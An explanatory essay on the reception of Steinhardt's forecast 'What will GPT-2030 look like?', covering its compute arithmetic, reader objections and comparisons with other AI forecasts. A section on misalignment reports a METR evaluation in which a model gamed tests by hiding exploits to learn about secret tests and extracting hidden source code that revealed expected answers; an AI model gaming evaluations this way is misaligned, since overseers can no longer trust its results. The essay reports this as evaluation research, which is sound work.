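# How Steinhardt's "What will GPT-2030 look like?" was received in debates over AI timelines

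## What did Steinhardt forecast, and how did he reach his numbers?

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecasts what large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, will be able to do in 2030. He published it on his blog, Bounded Regret, on 7 June 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Copies also appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where users debate the risks of advanced AI and "timelines", or estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability. Steinhardt is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former research scientist at OpenAI. He later co-founded Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory launched in October 2024, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biographical note from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI.

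The post begins with two surprises. GPT-4 had surprised many people, and a year earlier the mathematical ability of Google's model Minerva had surprised Steinhardt and many competitive forecasters. He blamed what he called zeroth-order forecasting, in which people look at the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. In a fast-moving field, that is usually too little. First-order forecasting means measuring how fast things have been improving, extending that rate forward, and then adjusting for likely slowdowns or speed-ups. He granted that zeroth-order forecasting helps if people do it properly, since anyone who had looked at the model OpenAI released before ChatGPT would have been less surprised by ChatGPT.

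"GPT-2030" is his name for the hypothetical model that this method projects. It would be superhuman at some specific tasks, including coding, hacking and mathematics. It would process words at 5 times the speed of human thought [0.5 to 20 times]. The organisation that trained it could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed [400,000 to 10 million]. Those copies would share what they learned, gaining about 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning per day. The model would also train on unfamiliar kinds of data, such as molecular structures and network traffic. The bracketed ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of Steinhardt's own probability distribution, which he thought was probably overconfident because he had modelled only the mainline case.

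### The 1.8 million years

Steinhardt derived his central number by comparing the computation needed to train a model with the computation needed to run it. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes one "forward pass" through the model. Anyone with enough computing power to train the model could then run a very large number of forward passes. Steinhardt called the ratio of training computation to running computation the training overhang.

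Steinhardt began with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Training it took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and one forward pass, which produces one token, takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The compute used in training would therefore be enough to produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. To convert this to human time, he assumed that a person thinks 380 words a minute, or roughly 500 tokens. At that rate, a person thinking day and night would produce about 260 million tokens a year and would need about 3,400 years to produce 9 × 10¹¹.

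The figure of 380 words a minute is Korba's 2016 estimate for "elliptic" thought, the abbreviated phrases in which people actually think. When Korba expanded these phrases into full sentences, the rate was about 4,200 words a minute. Steinhardt chose the lower figure because reading and listening speeds also cluster between 300 and 400. With the higher one, every human-equivalent quantity in the forecast would shrink about elevenfold, and a model at "5 times human speed" would run at a little under half human speed.

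Steinhardt next estimated how much the overhang would grow by 2030, for which he needed a scaling law. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a developer with more computation should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. People call this the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it. Since the computation used in training is proportional to model size times the amount of data, each should grow with the square root of the computation.

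Training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, according to the approximation used in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. The forward pass needed to produce one token takes about 2N. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3D, so the computation used for training could produce about three tokens of output for every token of training data. The overhang therefore grows in proportion to the dataset, which under the Chinchilla law grows with the square root of training computation.

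Steinhardt estimated training computation in 2030 at 10²⁸ FLOP, the geometric mean of two outside estimates, 4.7 × 10²⁸ from Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* and 2.3 × 10²⁷ from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. This is about 33,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3. Multiplying 3,400 years by the square root of 33,000, about 180, would give roughly 620,000 years.

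Steinhardt then corrected for GPT-3 being too large for the amount of text it was trained on. He estimated that the best model for the same training compute would have been a quarter of the size and needed a quarter of the compute to run, which raises the estimate to 2.5 million years. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which leads to nearly the same correction. Under that rule, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute suits a model of about 51 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion, or 3.4 times as many.

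The last and most subjective adjustment is for data. The Chinchilla law assumes that developers can always find more text, but Villalobos and colleagues had estimated in 2022 that high-quality language data would run out by 2026. Steinhardt calculated that if this were a hard limit, datasets and the overhang would each grow only 8-fold by 2030. But developers might also have models write their own training data. This takes computation, so more of the training compute would go to running the model, and he estimated that the overhang would then grow about 300-fold. He guessed that the actual growth would be between 12-fold and 200-fold, with a central estimate of 100-fold instead of 180-fold.

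Multiplying these figures gives 3,400 × 4 × 100 = 1.36 million years, but Steinhardt's figure is 1.8 million. He shows no step that would account for the difference; reaching 1.8 million would take a multiplier of about 130 instead of 100. The difference is small compared with his stated range, whose top is 25 times its bottom. That range is more a judgement than a calculation, since the same multiplication with the 12-fold case gives only about 160,000 years, well below his lower figure of 400,000.

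Developers now sometimes train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because small models are cheap to run afterwards. Steinhardt's list of departures from the law doesn't include this practice. Training on more data with the same computation increases the overhang, so his method underestimates it in this respect.

### Speed, and the trade between speed and copies

Steinhardt had much less of a trend to support his estimate of speed. Lev McKinney, who ran the tests for the post, had models count up from 1 and timed them at different output lengths, which separates the delay before a model starts from the rate at which it writes. GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human benchmark, and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 1,641. Small open models were faster still. In one family of these models, making the model k times larger slowed it by a factor of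 about k^0.6.

Bigger models would therefore push speeds down, while better chips and software would push them up. Steinhardt wrote that after more than ten hours with the data, he was mostly very uncertain which effect would be larger. He settled on 5 times human speed because he thought further gains would stop being useful to customers at roughly that point. That seems a sensible guess, but it is based on expected demand more than on extrapolating trends in speed.

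He added that an operator can choose a different speed. The operator can exchange k³ copies of a model for a single copy that runs k² times faster, at the price of a k-fold loss in throughput, the total output of all copies together. The argument comes from his earlier post *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*

A forward pass is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. Engineers cut each matrix into square blocks and give each block to one GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic. Every GPU handles a batch of inputs at once, one for each copy of the model in use. If engineers make the side of each block k times shorter and the batch k times smaller, each GPU has k³ times less arithmetic to do. But it also spends more of its time waiting for data, so it works at only 1/k of its former efficiency and finishes in k² times less time. Each matrix now occupies k² times as many GPUs and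 each batch serves k times fewer copies, so the same number of GPUs runs k³ times fewer copies.

With k = 5, each group of 125 copies becomes one copy that is 25 times faster, so 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed become 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed. Each one does a year's work in about three days, but total output per day falls to a fifth. The post originally had 360,000 copies instead of 14,400, and the Alignment Forum version of *What will GPT-2030 look like?* still does.

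Steinhardt's figure of 1.8 million simultaneous copies depends on a condition he doesn't state. His 1.8 million years of work is an amount of computation, and how quickly an organisation could use it depends on how much hardware it has. At 5 times human speed, 1.8 million copies would finish the work in 2.4 months, as he says. But an organisation could run that many at once only if its training hardware could complete the training run in about 2.4 months, or if it bought more hardware. Elsewhere in the post he allows for a training run of up to 1.2 years. Hardware that took 1.2 years to train the model could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, 300,000 at 5 times human speed, or 2,400 at 125 times.

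Delays in passing data between chips also put a physical limit on the trade. Steinhardt knew this but left the delays out of his analysis, and he expected the scheme to work for speed-ups of at least 100-fold. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, asked why, if the argument is right, companies do not serve their models much faster. He concluded that the delay grows as the work spreads over more GPUs, roughly with the square root of their number. Beyond some point, an extra GPU adds more delay than it saves in computing time, so even an operator who does not care about cost gains no speed by adding one.

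Erdil calculated top speeds of 106 to 215 tokens a second for five well-known models on Nvidia's H100 chips. If human speed is 500 tokens a minute, that is 13 to 26 times human speed. Reaching 125 times would take over 1,000 tokens a second, so tiling alone would not have brought those models close to it on that hardware. Later chips will do better, though Erdil found that each new Nvidia generation had raised speed at a given cost by only about a quarter. The ordinary speed of 5 times human looks safe, because the setups he judged the best value ran at 61 to 128 tokens a second, or 7 to 15 times human speed.

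### Shared learning and new kinds of data

Copies of a model have identical parameters, so an operator can average the adjustments each copy learns from its own conversations and apply the result to all of them. Steinhardt credited this argument to Geoffrey Hinton. A million copies that each learn for a day at human speed gain a million days of experience in total, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded down to 2,500.

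He reached the million copies in two ways. The first was the hardware estimate of 1.5 million copies at human speed. The second started from ChatGPT's roughly 13 million daily users in January 2023. If each user received a few minutes of text, the model produced about 50,000 person-days of output a day, and a twentyfold rise in use, which he thought fairly plausible, would bring that to a million. He expected learning from so many copies at once to waste little, since developers already trained on batches of millions of examples. The calculation measures how much experience reaches the model, on the assumption that a day of experience teaches a model about as much as it teaches a person.

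Steinhardt expected models to be trained on new kinds of data. Businesses would want models that could discuss proteins or engineering designs in ordinary language, and developers short of text would look for other large sources of data, with astronomy and genomics among the largest. A model trained on this data might have an intuitive grasp of stars or genes that no human has, but still be clumsy at simple physical tasks. He was much less sure about robots, and gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari by itself.

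### What the model could do, and for how long

Steinhardt based his forecasts of the model's abilities on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and on how quickly scores were rising. Minerva had reached 50% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, after a gain of more than 30 points in a year. Forecasters on Metaculus expected 92% by 2025. Their median year for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for secondary-school students, was 2028. They also expected a score of 80% in 2027 on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The best system Steinhardt cited had solved about a quarter of these, and he thought all but the very best human programmers would score below 80%. He had no comparable series of scores for hacking, and expected it to improve along with coding.

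None of these benchmarks measures research ability, so he also proposed his own test, in which the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego would get five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave a 50% chance that GPT-2030 would solve a larger share of them than the median faculty member, and in less than the median time. This prediction is more useful than "superhuman at maths" because someone could run the test.

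Steinhardt warned against picturing GPT-2030 as a crowd of sped-up humans. The model would be better than people at some things and worse at others, and physical experiments would still take time and money. The limit he stressed most was autonomy. Models in 2023 could reason for a few thousand tokens before they got stuck. His "very rough" guess was that GPT-2030 would keep going for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. At 5 times human speed, that means a person would have to step in every several hours.

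That limit shaped what he expected the model to be good for. Mathematics suits it because a computer can check a proof and no laboratory is needed, and he thought GPT-2030 could automate almost all mathematical research. In machine learning, he expected it to run experiments and write up the results while graduate students and researchers chose the direction and judged the output. Cyberattacks also suit it because it is easy to tell whether an attempt to break in has worked. He wrote that the model's impact might be larger still if it could run unsupervised for much longer than a few days.

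## What did readers object to, and how have the objections held up?

A LessWrong moderator "curated" the post, which recommends it to the site's whole readership, and compared it with *What 2026 looks like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 year-by-year story about AI. The moderator liked how concrete Steinhardt was, and wanted someone to describe a world in which people could quickly get a million hours of human thinking. Another commenter concluded from the forecast that AI with a major transformative effect on society should arrive by around 2030, though Steinhardt had said only that the impacts of AI "won't be small".

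Readers found one mistake. Steinhardt had written that an organisation could trade 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed for 360,000 copies at 125 times, each finishing a year's work in three days. Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI might take off, noticed that this would produce extra computation from the same chips, and a commenter passed the correction on. The slower copies together do 9 million years of work per year and the faster ones would do 45 million, although the trade is supposed to cut output to a fifth. Steinhardt had divided the number of copies by 5 instead of 5³, which made the number of faster copies 25 times too high. He fixed the mistake, and none of his other estimates depended on it.

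A later commenter argued that model speeds tend to fall after a launch. OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release, and later about 1,200. Assuming a human rate of 500 tokens a minute, it fell from 6 times human speed to 2.4 times. Even so, OpenAI had briefly passed Steinhardt's central estimate of speed for 2030 within about five months of his post.

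### The missing discussion of misalignment

Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, praised the post but said that misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, was "conspicuously absent". Steinhardt had written about people misusing GPT-2030 for cyberattacks and manipulation. Kokotajlo expected the model to understand its own situation, to think strategically and, with the right software around it, to pursue goals. He asked why such a model wouldn't be a powerful adversary of humanity, and considered three possible answers. The model might only follow instructions, and people would give it harmless ones. Training on human feedback might reliably prevent bad behaviour. Or the model might be an adversary too limited, or too well contained, to do lasting damage.

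Evidence from 2026 makes the gap look more serious. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

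A model that cheats on a test is far from being an adversary of humanity, and METR thinks its prompts can affect how often models cheat. Still, a reader planning for GPT-2030 would want to know whether the model will do a task or only appear to, and Steinhardt's post doesn't forecast this.

### The "GPT-2027" argument

Kokotajlo also argued that if GPT-2030 would massively speed up AI research, a "GPT-2027" should already speed it up substantially, so the abilities Steinhardt assigned to 2030 would arrive sooner. Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to run machine-learning experiments, but unlike Davidson's takeoff model, his forecast didn't account for earlier models speeding up progress toward GPT-2030.

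Another commenter made a stronger version of the same point and argued that models could search for better learning algorithms by running many automated experiments, using clues from how the brain is organised. Each advance would make the next one easier to find. The commenter expected growth in computing power and data to level off eventually, but saw no reason for this loop to stop before reaching human intelligence.

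By May 2026, METR was making a similar argument about a risk report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's reasoning missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research becomes fully automated. METR then examined Anthropic's internal data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

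That is close to what Kokotajlo described, and slightly ahead of his date. It was also faster than he had come to expect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, a co-author whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI.

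All this relies heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, and outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace.

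AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, about three years earlier than the forecasters Steinhardt cited had expected. The later acceleration can't have caused this, because July 2025 falls within the slower period METR uses as its baseline.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, doubts that the loop will make models dramatically different in nature. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips within a few years, and that experiments will become far easier to run. He thinks the engineering will arrive early, with "GPT-2027", but good research ideas will remain scarce.

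### From a day of work to weeks

Kokotajlo also asked where Steinhardt got his guess that GPT-2030 would work for several human-equivalent days without supervision. Kokotajlo predicted that once a model could reliably work for a day across many kinds of task, what it had learned would carry over to longer tasks, and it would very quickly progress to working for weeks, months and years.

One commenter doubted that ability is what limits how long a model can work without checking in. A worker on a long project could keep going without seeing the manager, but after a few days the worker's idea of what the manager wants would be out of date. The commenter argued that a model would need to check in for the same reason, however capable it was.

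The closest thing to a test is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates the length of each task and then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to that length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

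Twenty-seven hours is a little over three eight-hour working days, but just over one of the round-the-clock days that Steinhardt used for his human-equivalent years. Working days fit his own arithmetic better. He expected a person to step in "every several hours", and a model working at 5 times human speed would finish three working days' work in about five hours. If he meant working days, the three days he gave for 2030 were reached in 2026.

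But a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at only half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The model may take far less time than a person, so the horizon measures the difficulty of a task more than the time a model can run unattended. For GPT-5, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. If the same ratio held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, its horizon at 80% would be about five hours.

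The long horizons are also hard to measure. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, discussed a model whose horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that there were few very long tasks and that the human times for them were more often guesses. When METR (2026) updated the tests that January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, which should help.

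Ordinary work is harder still for the models. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

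These results are consistent with the commenter's comparison of models to workers with a manager, but they don't show whether the comparison is right, because a model that simply lacked judgement would also do badly. A task with a checkable answer can't show this either, because what the tester wants stays the same throughout and the model has nothing to lose track of.

The sudden jump that Kokotajlo predicted hasn't appeared yet either. He expected it once models could work reliably for a day across many diverse tasks, which they can't yet do. But time horizons are growing faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. If that rate holds, a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month by about September 2027 without a jump.

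### Do transformers have a ceiling?

The most technical objection came from a Twitter thread by a researcher who posts as xuan, which a reader copied to LessWrong. xuan respected Steinhardt but found the forecast "highly implausible" given the known limits of transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-4. xuan disputed the forecast of superhuman skill, but not the forecasts of speed, copies and new kinds of data.

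xuan cited three research papers. In one, transformers failed to learn certain formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. In the others, transformers trained on multi-step or recursive problems picked up shortcuts that worked on familiar examples, and did not learn the general procedure.

xuan argued more broadly from this that on any set of examples, however large, a big enough collection of special-case tricks can give the same answers as the true algorithm. Training a network with more data and computation therefore does not favor the true algorithm over these tricks. Developers could limit the network's size or supervise every step of its reasoning, but by then they would know enough about the algorithm to program it themselves.

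One person replied that such results don't account for how people use transformers in practice, since even simple software around the model lets it do more. Another pointed to GPT-4, which kept getting better. xuan was not persuaded, and agreed with a researcher who thought the big jump had come between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Asa Cooper Stickland noted that seven years was a decent amount of time to find something better than transformers. xuan agreed, but answered that anyone whose forecast relies on new algorithms should say so, and that Steinhardt's relied on scale. A LessWrong commenter thought new algorithms were the obvious thing to expect, since every version of GPT had brought some. The commenter added that anyone who ruled out superhuman skill would have to explain why researchers would fail to reproduce what the brain does.

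Later results count against xuan's objection about skill. The Olympiad sets new problems every year and requires full proofs, so shortcuts learned from old examples seem a poor explanation for the gold-medal result. But the best secondary-school students also win gold medals, so the result doesn't by itself show superhuman skill. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

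xuan's complaint about method has lasted better. Much of the progress came from reasoning training, in which a model writes out long attempts at a problem and developers reinforce those that reach the right answer. Newsroom America, reporting an account in MIT Technology Review, credits this kind of reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. Nothing in Steinhardt's extrapolation of computing power corresponds to it. It also sidesteps xuan's dilemma about supervision, since developers can check an answer without knowing the procedure that leads to it.

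It is harder to say how much of the progress reinforcement learning explains. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The slowdown hadn't come by November 2026, when time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still 10-fold a year. Greenblatt was less impressed in August 2025, writing that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jump.

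Steinhardt has a partial defence, because his forecast of mathematical ability allowed for new methods. He based it on the rise in test scores, which had come from new techniques as well as bigger models. He also listed improvements he thought were within easy reach, including better step-by-step reasoning and "autoformalization", the translation of ordinary mathematics into a language a computer can check. But the forecast gave no way to tell how much new methods would add, and the Olympiad gold came three years early.

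### What is a year of learning worth?

One commenter objected to Steinhardt's figure of 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning per day. The commenter argued that a person who is learning looks for gaps in what they know, follows a question for months and connects one subject with another, while a model that learns from its conversations only answers what people ask. People also mostly ask about things they expect the model to do well, so it gets the least practice where it is weakest. The commenter thought "human-equivalent" was the wrong word, but didn't claim that the resulting model would be stupid.

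This objection seems right. Steinhardt argues that combining lessons from many copies wastes little, but that concerns how efficiently a model learns from a given mix of examples. Learning efficiently doesn't make up for a mix that leaves out what the model most needs.

The objection is weaker for manipulation, the use of shared learning that worried Steinhardt most. A model that talks to a million people for an hour each gets 114 years of conversation, which is the kind of practice it would need. Reasoning training also restores some of the exploration that the commenter said was missing, since the model tries many routes to an answer. But the developers still choose the problems, and the method works best where a computer can check the result.

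### Would better hacking help attackers or defenders?

Steinhardt had grouped hacking with mathematics, and one commenter objected that hackers, unlike mathematicians, face an opponent. The commenter argued that if a defender spends 10 hours securing a system and an attacker spends 100 hours looking for a way in, the attacker may succeed. If they spend 1,000 and 100,000 hours on a system of similar size, the attacker's chances are much worse, even though the ratio of the attacker's hours to the defender's has grown tenfold, because at some point the defender can prove mathematically that the software is safe. Others added that defenders would already have checked important software with the previous AI model.

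Another reader answered that all this assumes defenders fix the flaws they find, citing a study of 127 home routers in which every one had flaws and 46 had received no security update in the past year. Often no company has both the means and the incentive to fix a device after selling it. Even if the software were perfect, an attacker could still trick the people who control it.

Readers also challenged Steinhardt's claim that ChatGPT had already produced polymorphic malware, which changes its own code to avoid detection, and that this was an advanced ability. One commenter said they had made such malware as a university project. Another pointed out that the linked article seemed only to sketch malware that would call on ChatGPT during an attack. Steinhardt removed the link.

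Steinhardt's forecast that hacking would improve along with coding came true well before 2030. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. A commenter had proposed nearly the same approach in 2023, a norm of giving defenders access first.

It didn't prevent a sharp rise that autumn in attacks by people using AI agents. So far, better hacking has not clearly favoured defenders. They may still win in the long run, but only if they install the fixes.

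## How do its numbers compare with those of Epoch AI and Ajeya Cotra?

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra asked when AI would become transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Steinhardt asked what would exist by 2030. He gave no arrival date for transformative AI, so their forecasts can only be compared on the quantities both needed, mainly the size of future training runs and the number of copies a developer could run afterwards.

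Cotra's method, biological anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and how much a developer could afford each year as chips get cheaper, budgets grow and algorithms improve. In her model, transformative AI arrives when a developer can afford the required amount.

Cotra took her guesses for the first estimate from biology. The largest, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, covers all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. The more moderate ones start from a single human brain. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors*, Cotra assumed that a brain-like model would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Training it would take about 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by its "horizon", the time before it gets feedback on how well it did. The horizon is a second for playing a slot machine and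 might be ten years for starting a company.

Her weighted average of these anchors put transformative AI in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040.

Steinhardt and Cotra differ sharply on how much a given amount of computation can achieve. Steinhardt judged ability from test scores, while Cotra based her estimates on comparisons with brains. Epoch AI puts Cotra's median anchor at about 2.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, over two million times the 10²⁸ FLOP that Steinhardt assumed for 2030. Unless algorithms improved enormously, GPT-2030 would fall far short of that anchor, yet Steinhardt expected it to automate almost all mathematical research.

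### What Steinhardt took from Epoch

Steinhardt built his forecast partly from Epoch's numbers, so they aren't an independent check on it. His main source for training computation was a 2022 projection by Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. They found that computation in large training runs had doubled about every six months since deep learning took off, compared with roughly every 20 months before. Budgets can't outgrow the economy forever, so they assumed that growth would eventually fall back to the older rate. They gave 75% weight to a scenario in which fast growth lasts about eight more years, 20% to twelve years and 5% to eighteen, and simulated 10,000 possible paths.

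The central result for 2030 was 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10²⁹. Steinhardt gives the top of the range as 3.0 × 10³⁰, which is ten times too high. The error did not affect his own uncertainty estimate, which he took from Metaculus.

Steinhardt averaged Epoch's central figure with the lower one from Metaculus. Under his square-root rule, his estimate of 1.8 million years of work would have been about 3.9 million with Epoch's figure alone and about 860,000 with the Metaculus figure alone.

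Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of when high-quality text would run out also came from Epoch researchers, as did the 1.2-year limit on training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues described their figures as "projections, not predictions" because they had only extended past trends. Steinhardt used those figures as an input to a forecast of what would happen.

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* broadly resembles Steinhardt's forecast. It treats more computation as the key to progress and predicts that the physical side of scientific research will have advanced less by 2030 than the digital side.

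### The dispute over copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation where Cotra wrote her report, followed her method in 2022 to estimate how many copies of a human-level model its developer could run. He estimated that the amount of computation used to train the model could run 100 million copies for a year each. Steinhardt's equivalent figure is 1.8 million, 56 times fewer.

Much of the gap comes from the size of the training run. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ FLOP, a hundred times Steinhardt's figure. Under the Chinchilla law, a run that large supports ten times as many copies, so Steinhardt's method would give 18 million. Steinhardt thought 100 million was "a bit high".

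The remaining gap between Karnofsky's figure and Steinhardt's is a factor of 5.6. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which builds on Cotra's work, also gave a larger number than Steinhardt's. Steinhardt guessed that his estimate differed from both mainly because of how he treated the shortage of language data. His own arithmetic doesn't support that explanation for Karnofsky's figure. The shortage lowered his estimate of growth in the overhang from 180-fold to 100-fold. Undoing that would multiply his 18 million by 1.8, to about 32 million, still only a third of Karnofsky's number.

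The rest seems to come from how much computation each of them thought a copy would need. Karnofsky's figures imply about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per copy, while Steinhardt's, extended to a training run of the same size, imply nearly 2 × 10¹⁵. Cotra's method bases this number on an estimate of the brain's computation, and more training compute doesn't change it. Under the Chinchilla law, developers would use part of any extra training compute to train a bigger model, so each copy would need more computation to run.

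Developers have so far built models that need much less computation to run than either approach suggests. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 takes between 1 × 10¹¹ and 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, about the same as GPT-3 five years earlier. Steinhardt's figures for 2030 imply roughly 2 × 10¹³, about 60 times as many as GPT-3 used.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on OpenAI's stock of chips and ChatGPT's traffic. At 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's figure for human speed, that equals the output of about 26 million copies running day and night. He had expected GPT-2030's developer to have enough hardware for 1.5 million.

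OpenAI reached that level because each token took much less compute than Steinhardt expected, not because it had more hardware. Its chips for running models did about 10²⁵ operations a day, less than half the daily rate his 2030 developer would need to finish training in 1.2 years. A 2030 model may be larger and need more compute per token, so his figure for that year could still turn out to be reasonable.

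### When one task takes a million tokens

A token from a model that reasons at length represents less human work than Steinhardt's conversion assumes. He counted an hour of human thought as about 30,000 tokens. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR software tasks that take a person an hour. That is 3 to 33 times Steinhardt's figure.

With this correction, the 26 million copies become 0.8 to 8 million. If GPT-2030 were equally wordy, its 1.8 million years of work would shrink to between 54,000 and 540,000 years. At 5 times human speed, a model writes 2,500 tokens a minute, so a task that takes a person an hour would take it between 40 minutes and nearly seven hours.

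Steinhardt anticipated part of this problem. He noted that models use more words than people to do the same work, but thought developers could train them to be less wordy. Reasoning training has instead rewarded models for writing more where it helps them reach the right answer. The correction doesn't apply to every task, though. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take. There may therefore be no single rate for converting tokens to human time.

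Epoch combined the two ways of counting into a central estimate of 7 million "digital workers", each working an eight-hour day, with a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computation by the 10¹⁵ operations a second often assumed for a human brain would give only about 100,000. Brain-based estimates therefore give more copies than Steinhardt's method when the training run is enormous, but far fewer than Epoch's token-based count for the models of 2025.

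Each token also takes longer to produce in a long task, because the model has to read back what it has stored about everything earlier in the task. This takes time even when the chips have spare arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran one large open model. The estimate was about 20 billion for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but 500 million for requests with 128,000, which is closer to how some AI agents work. Steinhardt assumed that every token takes the same chip time, so his method would overstate how many such agents a given stock of chips can run.

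Hardware is growing fast enough to absorb much of this. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as fast as its raw computing power. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of memory chips to estimate that the AI hardware made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 to 171 million.

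These totals are worldwide, whereas Steinhardt counted the copies one organisation could run. A company with a tenth of that hardware could still run 3 to 17 million agents, more than his 1.8 million and up to three years earlier than he forecast, though it is less certain how much work each agent would do.

### Training runs and speed so far

Training computation at first grew faster than Epoch had projected. In 2022, Epoch projected a central figure of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2025, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10²⁶. In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, released that July, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the upper bound.

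In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although it put long-run growth in training compute at about fivefold a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to companies spending much of their computing power on experiments to find better training methods before committing to another huge run. It adds that Grok 4 had trained on more data than any other model without being markedly better than smaller rivals.

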